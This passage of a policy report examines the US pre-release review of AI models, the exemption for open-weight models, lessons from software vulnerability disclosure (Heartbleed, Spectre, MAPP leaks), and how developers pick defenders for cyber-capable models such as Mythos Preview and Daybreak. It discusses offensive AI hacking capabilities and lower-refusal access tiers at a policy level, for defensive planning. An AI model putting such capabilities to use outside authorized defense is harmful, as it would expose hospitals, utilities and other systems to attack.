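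The simplest explanation for the exemption is that open models are not yet good enough to need the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. It notes that open models don't yet match the top American ones, but doesn't present this as the administration's reason. Later reports that officials might include open models once they reach the frontier make this explanation more plausible.

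A second explanation is that the administration wants more American open models and doesn't want to slow them down. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan backed open models and argued that the United States must lead in them, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Sacks has also publicly championed open weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* cautiously links this policy to the exclusion, but the link is an inference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution goes further in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), suggesting that the administration fears a "closed AI oligopoly" more than it fears Chinese competition.

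Lobbying may have played a part. In late July, large technology companies were publicly supporting open weights, some of them for commercial reasons. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models to run, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meetings. Nvidia staff then took part in those meetings, where open models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests a possible connection, but nobody has reported that Huang asked for the exemption or that anything he said led to it.

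Open models may also be exempt because the framework depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with Washington, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But this doesn't explain why American developers of open models, who could take part if invited, are also exempt, unless officials worried about delaying them while their Chinese rivals released freely.

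### Whether the exemption will last

Officials described the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached "frontier-level capabilities".

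Such an extension might change little at first. If "frontier-level" means as capable as the best current models, an open model four months behind would not be reviewed, even if it had the same capabilities that brought a closed model into the review four months earlier. The extension would cover many more open releases if officials applied the fixed threshold in section 3(a) of the order.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that the change has happened. On October 1, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was warning against overregulating AI, according to Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. The industry has kept up its pressure. In an August letter, Microsoft compared open weights to the open-source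 software that American companies and federal agencies already rely on. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### Relief and worry among open-model developers

Developers exempt from review can release their models sooner. In the October example, a closed-model developer that used both windows in full would release its model to the public 51 days after finishing it, while an open-model developer could publish as soon as its model was ready. Nolan reports that some people see this as an advantage for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that Chinese open-source companies could also benefit, which was probably not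 what the administration wanted.

According to Nolan, others in the open-model business fear that the exemption will drive customers to closed models that look "government-approved". A bank, for example, might prefer to run an open model privately, but its risk department has to defend the choice, and a closed model that federal officials have tested is easier to defend than an open one they have not.

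The order creates no certificate, and the benchmark is classified, so a developer may be able to say little more than that it took part. Even that could influence a cautious buyer. Ropes & Gray says companies that stay out of the framework may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation as competitors join. An open-model developer could suffer the same damage without having had the choice to join.

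Smaller companies also don't know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, did attend. The news site Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that weren't at the preview might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer. Section 3(b) of the order would let any developer ask the government whether its model is covered, but if the framework covers only closed models, the answer for an open model is no, regardless of its hacking ability.

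## How far does the disclosure of software flaws serve as a model?

Since the late 1980s, people who find flaws in software have faced much the same problem as a developer about to publish a powerful model. They know of a danger before the public does, a few others could reduce it if they knew too, and criminals may discover it at any time. Finders usually respond with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Many proposals for early access to AI models borrow from this practice, which has public rules and a long record of successes and failures.

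### From a private report to a public notice

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image file can take over any program that uses a certain free software library to open it. The researcher privately sends the library's maintainers instructions for reproducing the flaw. If they don't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that checks reports and passes them on to the software's makers. Once the maintainers have the report, they validate it by reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is.

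Next they work out who else is affected. A phone maker, a browser company and a manufacturer of hospital scanners may all have built the library into their products. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats such "multiparty" cases separately from those with one finder and one maker, because everyone has to agree on a publication date. Until then the companies are under an embargo, meaning they keep the flaw secret while they write and test their fixes. They then publish the fixes with a notice that describes the flaw, usually under a standard identifying number.

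The hospital is still exposed until someone updates its scanners. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, describes a delay that can occur earlier, between the library's maintainers finishing a fix and the scanner's manufacturer adding it to its product. Project Zero therefore began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without saying what the flaw was.

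### A deadline the maker cannot extend at will

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Software makers can ask for more time, but CERT/CC decides. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the count starts from the first attempt to contact the maker, so a company can't delay publication by not replying.

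Project Zero changed its deadlines on November 13, 2026. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, and will cut this to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and 30 days on January 3, 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). AI companies, whose models now find many flaws, have their own policies. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 30 or 45, depending on severity. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to a strict timeline.

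| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in early December 2026 | Announced change | Can the maker get more time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Sometimes, if CERT/CC agrees |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | Only in rare exceptions |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | Yes, if Anthropic agrees |
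| OpenAI | None | None | Publication usually waits for the maker's consent |

Deadlines matter because a maker that controls the date has little reason to hurry. Fixing a flaw takes engineers away from other work, and the customers at risk don't know enough to complain. Google's researchers let makers choose the timing for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), in a set of answers that the team has since updated. (Project Zero reserves the phrase "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older arrangement, although most people use it for deadline policies too.)

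Project Zero gave software makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reported. Of the 1,927 flaws handled between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period that the team allowed at the time. The other 60 became public without a patch. One maker's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

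These figures have no comparison group, and few companies would ignore a report from Google. Project Zero also acknowledges that some software makers prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come at other researchers' expense. Still, the difference from the earlier decade is large, and similar researchers were reporting similar flaws in both periods.

The threat to publish works only if software makers believe it. Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. On November 3, 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, the public list kept by Google's Project Zero team, showed six reports of flaws still unfixed after their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Anthropic has been less strict. When it announced its shorter deadlines, it said that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day limit without being published,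 and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

An embargo assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found with another. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now use a model to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing details, to give users time to install it. It has dropped that delay because waiting gave a false sense of secrecy.

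At first, the new rule delays publication of flaws that makers fix quickly. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Now both become public on day 90, unless the maker asks for earlier publication. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, no flaw will stay secret longer than it would have under the old rule.

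Software makers persuaded Project Zero to shorten its deadlines gradually. They warned that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving how they fix flaws, and that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

Some embargoes already fail within hours. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reports that others had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

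In the mailing-list exchange *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who had predicted "the death of embargoes" and now releases fixes immediately, leaving telltale details out of the description. Another participant objected that companies building on the software then overlook fixes they need. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote in the same discussion that the volume of new reports was overwhelming a process that limits embargoes to 90 days.

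### Heartbleed and the companies nobody told

In 2014, about half a million secure web servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which is free software that encrypts internet traffic. An attacker could send such a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in memory. That might include passwords or the private key that protects the whole site.

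A timeline in the Illawarra Mercury shows who learned of the OpenSSL flaw and when. Google had written a patch by March 21. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, patched its servers on March 31. Google did not tell OpenSSL, whose developers could fix the flaw for everybody, until April 1, after it had notified some infrastructure companies. Akamai, which competes with CloudFlare, patched on April 4. The Linux company Red Hat heard late on April 6 and emailed other Linux distributors early the next day, hours before OpenSSL made the flaw public.

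Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's national cyber emergency team learned of Heartbleed when the public did. Some of Yahoo's services stayed vulnerable for up to 48 hours afterwards. On April 8, attackers used the flaw to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 people from Canada's tax agency. A week after publication, attackers also used it against Community Health Systems, a US hospital chain, and took the records of 4.5 million patients.

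The embargo ended because a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently. OpenSSL received Codenomicon's report through Finland's cyber security center, feared that attackers might have found the flaw too, and published the same day. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish center thought OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret longer so that more websites could patch first, though he accepted that telling more people would have made a leak more likely.

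Security specialists disagreed about Google's conduct. Some called it selfish, while the analyst Patrick Gray thought Google was reasonable to repair its own servers first. But no public rule determined who got early notice. Google would not say whom it had told, and people in the industry assumed that CloudFlare had heard through regular contact with Google's engineers. An AI developer that picks early recipients from its customers and acquaintances would be open to the same complaint.

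### Meltdown, Spectre and the long embargo

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on the work early. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in this design that let one program read another's secrets. Jann Horn of Project Zero alerted the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017, according to Communications of the ACM, and several other research teams later found the flaws too. The makers of processors and operating systems had to work together to fix them. They agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Project Zero made a rare exception to its 90-day disclosure deadline.

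The flaws stayed secret for 216 days, six fewer than planned. The news site The Register broke the story on January 2, and the companies published the next day. The main clue was the repair itself, because Linux developers work in public. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who said their changes looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline." According to All About Circuits, many engineers were still testing their patches because they thought they had another week.

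The US government learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws when the public did. Intel informed US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team, on January 3, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Intel had already told some customers, including Chinese technology companies. When Congress asked about this, Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help protect users, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

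Intel followed the usual practice of giving early notice to people who can fix something. The US executive order of June 2026 instead puts the government first. That makes sense if the aim is to inform officials, but the disclosure of software flaws offers little precedent for it. The EU has moved some way in this direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 11, 2026 has required manufacturers to report certain software flaws to the authorities.

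### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning program

The disclosures of Heartbleed and Spectre both relied on one-off arrangements. Microsoft has run a permanent program since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Security companies that sign nondisclosure agreements receive details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that antivirus and firewall products can recognize attacks from the day of release.

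In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognized data from his confidential report in the code. That May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its advance-notice program for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. Gray had this program in mind when he told the Illawarra Mercury that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves."

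MAPP came under suspicion again in July 2025, after attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. According to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft later traced the first attacks to July 7, the day before it released patches. The patches were incomplete, and by late July investigators had counted about 400 victims.

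Childs thought a leak was the most likely explanation, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether there had been one. The timing suggests a leak but proves little, because the contest had shown publicly that SharePoint could be broken, and a capable attacker might have found the same flaws without help. The more often people rediscover flaws with AI, the harder it will be to tell a leak from independent discovery, and so to hold members to their agreements.

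Microsoft responded in August 2025 by no longer sharing sample attack code with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a written description when the patches came out. Giving defenders hosted access to a model but not its weights is a similar restriction.

Project Zero avoids the problem by generally sharing its reports only with the maker. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A defender window can't be limited to so few recipients, because the people who need to act are spread across thousands of organizations.

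### The Aspen proposal

In May 2026 Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, published the fullest attempt to apply disclosure practice to AI models, under the name "Responsible Advanced Access". Its four authors all work for Comcast, the US cable and internet company, and write in their own names rather than the institute's. Comcast has a stake in the argument because it runs communications networks and would be an obvious candidate for early access.

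The paper's complaint is that developers of frontier models alone decide who gets early access. No single developer knows all the equipment that power companies, phone networks and banks depend on, so whole sectors may be missed. A company left out can't tell whether the reason was its risk, its relevance or its connections, and meanwhile a competitor inside the program gains a commercial advantage. The paper also warns that releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them will raise costs later. It wants public rules that answer five questions:

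- Who is eligible? The paper favors organizations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public safety, and those with technology especially likely to yield useful findings.
- What must participants do? They would handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share what they learn.
- In what order does access widen? A phased start would let repairs begin before more people have the capability.
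- Who convenes and coordinates? The paper suggests existing bodies, such as the councils through which each infrastructure sector deals with the government.
- Who defines the rules of use, and what happens to anyone who breaks them?

The paper argues that none of this requires "heavy regulation or new licensing regimes." Disclosure of software flaws is a fair precedent on that point, since it spread largely through custom and voluntary standards, and governments added legal protections for researchers later. BSA (2026), the software industry's trade group, similarly called in June for a structured and predictable way to give trusted defenders advance access.

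But the five questions don't cover time limits. The paper calls for access in phases without saying how long any phase should last or what happens if defenders aren't ready when it ends. It says coordination made software repairs faster, but Project Zero found that software makers remained slow until researchers imposed deadlines.

The paper also barely addresses developers that refuse to take part. A researcher who finds a software flaw can pressure its maker without help from the law, because the researcher can publish the flaw if the maker does nothing. Defenders have no similar way to pressure an AI developer, which can publish its weights without giving them early access. The claim that no licensing is needed therefore holds for developers that want to cooperate. For the others, the proposal would need another source of pressure, such as customers who insist on early access for defenders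 or a law that requires a waiting period.

### A flaw report compared with a model

| | Software flaw | AI model before its weights are published |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A description of one defect, often with code that demonstrates it | A tool that can find defects nobody has described yet |
| Who can fix it | The maker of the software | The developer can change the model; only the makers and operators of other systems can repair those |
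| How many must act | Often one maker, sometimes dozens of companies | Potentially thousands of makers, plus everyone who runs their products |
| Is there a patch? | Usually | One for each flaw found, and none for the model once its weights are public |
| Who sets the clock | The finder or a coordinator | The developer, unless a law or agreement says otherwise |
| What ends the secrecy | A fix, the deadline, a leak or rediscovery | Release, theft, or a rival's equivalent model |

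The largest difference is in the first three rows. A flaw report describes a specific defect, and it is usually obvious who should receive it. Defenders who are given a model still have to search for flaws, and those they find will be the responsibility of people who may not know that anyone is looking.

Anthropic has used its models to search for flaws in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 of those flaws had patches, according to its public record of the program. Each report began a separate disclosure process with the software's maker, with its own deadline. The models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, but outside security firms had been able to review only 6,376 of them. These figures leave out commercial software and the organizations that have to install each fix.

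Each flaw that defenders report during a defender window has its own embargo, which may end after the model's weights are published. Suppose defenders get a model 30 days before publication and report a serious software flaw on day 10. If the software's maker has 30 days to respond, as under Anthropic's timetable for 2027, its deadline is day 40. For the last ten of those days, anyone can download the same model and use it to look for the flaw.

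The group that finds the flaws also has to share its findings with others. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic at first restricted what members of Project Glasswing could pass on, and later allowed them to share findings outside the project. When a flaw appears in many projects, Anthropic aims to inform every affected maintainer before publication, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The company can't inform maintainers of flaws that nobody has found yet, and those flaws remain after the window closes.

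The case for publishing also differs. A software flaw is already in people's computers before anyone discloses it, and disclosure tells them what to repair or switch off. Withholding a model's weights does keep that model from attackers for a time, and publishing them gives defenders a useful tool but doesn't tell them what to fix. Disclosure deadlines have been shortened on the argument that attackers will soon find the flaw anyway. That argument applies to a model only to the extent that rivals are close to matching it.

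Deadlines also put pressure on different people in the two cases. The public learns which company missed a Project Zero deadline, but if defenders don't finish before a model's release, the hospital whose supplier was slow bears the consequences, and nobody may ever connect them with the early-access period.

### A capability no maker can patch

Suppose testers find that a model about to be released can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus. The vulnerability would be in the human body, which no company can fix with a software update. Defenders would have to include vaccine and drug developers, public health laboratories, hospitals, and the companies that make DNA to order.

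The DNA companies come closest to having a patch. Many of them run software that checks orders against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, scientists led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. They had privately warned the DNA companies and the software's makers, and most of the makers improved their products before publication. The improved versions still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. This was close to ordinary disclosure, and it succeeded because the weakness was in software that somebody maintained.

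Vaccine developers can do nothing similar in a few weeks. Even in 2020, the first widely used Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization. Developers also need to know which virus to prepare for, and they could not work that out from a model that helps with many viruses. Hospitals could stock protective equipment and laboratories could widen their surveillance, but these general preparations would be worth making whether or not the model was released.

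Test reports on AI models may also need to stay secret for longer than the details of software flaws. A software maker can eventually publish the details of a flaw because a patch has made them less dangerous, but a report that explains how a model helps to make a virus may stay dangerous indefinitely. Testers would have to share such a report with very few people and never publish its details, so a deadline for full disclosure would do harm.

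In this case the developer is in the position of a software maker. Before release, it can retrain the model without the dangerous material or decide to keep the weights private. Testers who report to the developer act like security researchers but lack their leverage, because the developer already wants to publish. For biological dangers, a window before release is therefore mainly useful for testing and changing the model. Early access for defenders adds little unless testers identify a specific safeguard that someone can strengthen in time.

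### What to borrow

Fixed deadlines are the part of software flaw disclosure that applies best here, though in a consultation window they would mainly restrain the government. CERT/CC starts counting when it first tries to contact a software maker, so the maker cannot gain time by not responding. Similarly, a review period that started on the day the developer offered access would protect developers from slow officials. Defenders might still not finish before the period ended. Disclosure policies allow for this with narrow exceptions written in advance, such as a 14-day extension for a maker who is close to a fix.

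The practice of publishing rules in advance also carries over to models. Project Zero gave software makers more than a year's notice of its 30-day deadline and simplified its policy so that both sides could automate it. It also announces that it has reported a flaw without giving the details. A developer or agency could similarly announce that a model had entered an early-access window, and when the window would end, without revealing what the model could do. The US framework of August 2026 is unpublished and offers nothing comparable.

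A neutral coordinator may be even more useful for models than for single flaws, because someone has to merge duplicate findings and track down thousands of owners. CERT/CC can do this partly because it doesn't sell the software. The clearinghouse in the June 2026 order has the right task, but one of its members, the NSA, also uses flaws to spy, so some software makers may hesitate to share flaws that haven't been repaired.

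The finder's power to force a repair doesn't apply to the release of model weights, and neither does the expectation that a patch will end the danger. Once a maker fixes a software flaw and users install the update, that flaw is gone for good. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them to search for flaws, including in software written after the early-access period ended.

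## Which defenders should get the model first, and in what form?

A model that finds software flaws could help almost anyone who writes or runs programs. Each recipient can use it to fix flaws, but also adds another way the model could reach an attacker, so a developer offering early access has to choose who gets it.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each recipient has the same probability q of leaking the model during the window, and that a leak by one makes a leak by another no more likely. The chance that none of n recipients leaks is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is

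1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 63 percent with 100. With 200 recipients, roughly the size of Anthropic's Project Glasswing after June 2026, it is 87 percent. Keeping the risk to 10 percent with 100 recipients would require each one's chance of leaking to be about 0.1 percent.

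Nobody knows the real value of q, and it surely differs between a bank and a small water utility. Recipients also aren't independent, because two that rely on the same contractor can fail together. And n leaves out others through whom outsiders can get access, such as the developer's vendors. The Next Web and Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors on the day the company announced the model.

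The first recipient adds one percentage point to the risk of a leak, while the 101st adds only about 0.4, because by then somebody has probably leaked already. If a single leak does all the damage, it therefore makes sense to keep the group very small or, once it is large, to admit nearly everyone who could help. If the developer can shut off a leaked account, each leak does limited damage, and the total depends on the expected number of leaks, n × q, which rises by the same amount with every recipient. The number of defenders a developer can safely admit therefore depends on the form of access it gives them.

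### What each kind of defender can fix

Suppose ten companies write the software that ninety hospitals use, and each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the model. Giving it only to the companies carries a 10 percent risk of a leak. Including the hospitals raises the risk to 63 percent, and each hospital can repair only its own systems. If the model goes instead to the companies and three security firms that look after the hospitals, there are 13 recipients and the risk is 12 percent. A break-in at one of those firms could expose thirty hospitals at once, but the lower risk of a leak is still a reason to prefer recipients whose work protects many others.

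| Recipient | What it can fix | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of widely used software | Flaws in their own products, for every customer | Customers who don't install the update, and products too old to get one |
| Open-source maintainers | Flaws in code that many other products contain | Products whose makers are slow to adopt the fix |
| Security firms and network providers | Attacks on their clients, which they can detect or block before a patch exists | The flaw itself, and everyone who is not a client |
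| Operators of essential services | Their own settings, custom code and unsafe connections | Flaws in equipment they bought from others |
| Government agencies | Their own systems, including software that only they use | Systems they don't run, except through warnings and advice |

The third row is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that network providers can block likely attacks with new firewall rules while fixes are still on their way. That gives some protection to a hospital that can't patch this month. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that Glasswing doesn't cover software the US government builds for itself, and that only the government can secure it.

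Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, describe ranking defenders by reach, which favors cloud companies and security firms that already serve many customers, or by consequence, which favors operators whose failure would do the most harm. They would define those operators narrowly, because the official US list of critical infrastructure is broad enough to include shopping malls. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and would also consider how long each service takes to restore. A well-protected part of the power grid may be back within hours, but a damaged water plant could take days to restore.

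They also prioritize firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. The security company Mandiant found that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in such devices. The two rankings agree here because few companies make the devices and many essential services sit behind them.

### Promote, manage or deny

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that developed differential access, makes the choice of recipients depend on how dangerous the model is. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out three approaches:

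- *Promote access*: for lower-risk capabilities, the developer lets everyone in and encourages important defenders to use them.
- *Manage access*: for medium-risk capabilities, the developer controls who gets them and gives priority to chosen defenders.
- *Deny by default*: for capabilities on a par with those of a national hacking agency, the developer admits only a select few defenders.

Under all three, the developer rates possible recipients on how securely they could use the model and how much society or other defenders depend on them. These ratings often conflict. A water utility with one part-time technician rates high on importance but low on security, and IAPS's memo doesn't settle which should count for more. Using a security firm, as in the hospital example, is one way to avoid this conflict, since the utility gets protection without holding an account.

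The scheme assumes that a developer can keep controlling access, so for an open-weight model the two stricter approaches can only be temporary stages before open access. If a model belongs in the "deny by default" class and will still be there in 30 days, the scheme gives the developer a reason not to publish the weights at all. IAPS also advises developers to consider how others could change a model by fine-tuning it, so an open-weight model may belong in a stricter class than its ordinary behavior suggests.

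### Project Glasswing's members

Anthropic's initial policy was close to "deny by default". When it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

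The original group was selected by reach, and it covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware poorly. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in those sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the closest thing to a published selection rule. Partners had to be organizations whose code, if successfully attacked, could lead to catastrophe, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access.

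Outsiders can't check how well the choices fit the rule. Anthropic declined to name the new members, Reuters reported (Dastin, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that some identified themselves, including the industrial security firm Dragos, the British telecoms company BT and the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi.

On October 6, Anthropic moved from inviting defenders toward letting them apply. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. Anthropic aims to answer lowest-tier applicants in two days and middle-tier applicants in two weeks, though high demand has made middle-tier answers take longer. It sets no target for the top tier because it reviews each of those applications with the US government. A month-long early-access window could easily close before such a review ended, so a developer planning one would need to vet recipients before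 the window opened.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI instead admitted large numbers of people after checking who they were. It opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." The company wanted objective tests, such as proof of identity, that software could eventually apply without human judgment.

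OpenAI still gave the people it admitted different levels of access. By May there were three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and went to a small group that protected critical infrastructure. In August, OpenAI set out two tiers under the name Daybreak.

| Program and tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
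|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers and individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations that test defenses by attacking them; up to 75 users each | Authorized break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers; up to 25 users each | The riskiest authorized tests |
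| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved organizations and individuals | General models without the outer layer of security filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations and individuals doing advanced research | A specialized hacking model that rarely refuses |

By early September, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of these, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a smaller group of testers, but an open-weight release can't be divided among users in this way.

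Small public bodies got more attention in the fall. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), giving priority to water systems, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides shared security services to thousands of local public bodies, combines the models with training and hands-on help. About a week later, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government entity, including state, local and tribal ones, for Daybreak Blue.

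### Why CISA was two months late

CISA, the US agency whose job includes helping hospitals and utilities, was not among the first recipients of Mythos Preview. On April 21, two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA but that the agency did not have access to the model, although other parts of the government did. Axios separately reported that the NSA was already using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

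CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, about two months after the announcement. DiMolfetta (2026) adds in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House. The reasons for the delay aren't public. Shortages of money and staff may have limited what CISA could do with the model anyway. The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

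With a hosted model, CISA could start late and still be useful. If Anthropic had published the weights after 30 days, CISA would have received the model about a month after attackers did.

### Access and defense

IAPS's researchers now put less weight on who gets access and more on what happens afterwards. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that restricting a model is like a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to respond but doesn't cure the disease. Defenders have to use that time, and many need help to do so. A water utility has no use for a general-purpose model and credits unless someone uses them to build a tool that works with its pumps and controllers.

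One proposal is a government-backed program that would decide which defenders need help first, turn models into finished tools, and send people to install them. National laboratories could build digital copies of industrial control systems so that engineers could test the tools without risking a real plant. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a similar effort for hospitals, with automated tools for finding and patching flaws. To install the tools, the program would place engineers inside utilities and ports that can't afford to hire them.

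Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want governments to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the best ones. Early access to a forthcoming open-weight model could help if its makers price it low, because defenders could build tools before the weights are published and keep running them afterwards on their own machines.

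The best evidence on early access comes from firms that needed it least. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large US technology companies in Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access. The US companies already employed engineers who could check a finding and write a patch, so the result can't be applied to a hospital. It is consistent with the argument that access helps where those skills exist.

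### Weights, hosted models and findings

A developer can give defenders the weights, let them use the model on the developer's servers, or run the model for them and share only the findings.

| Form | What defenders can do | What a leak exposes | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | The whole model | No |
| Hosted model | Point the model at their own systems and ask follow-up questions | Use of the model until someone notices | Yes, by closing the account |
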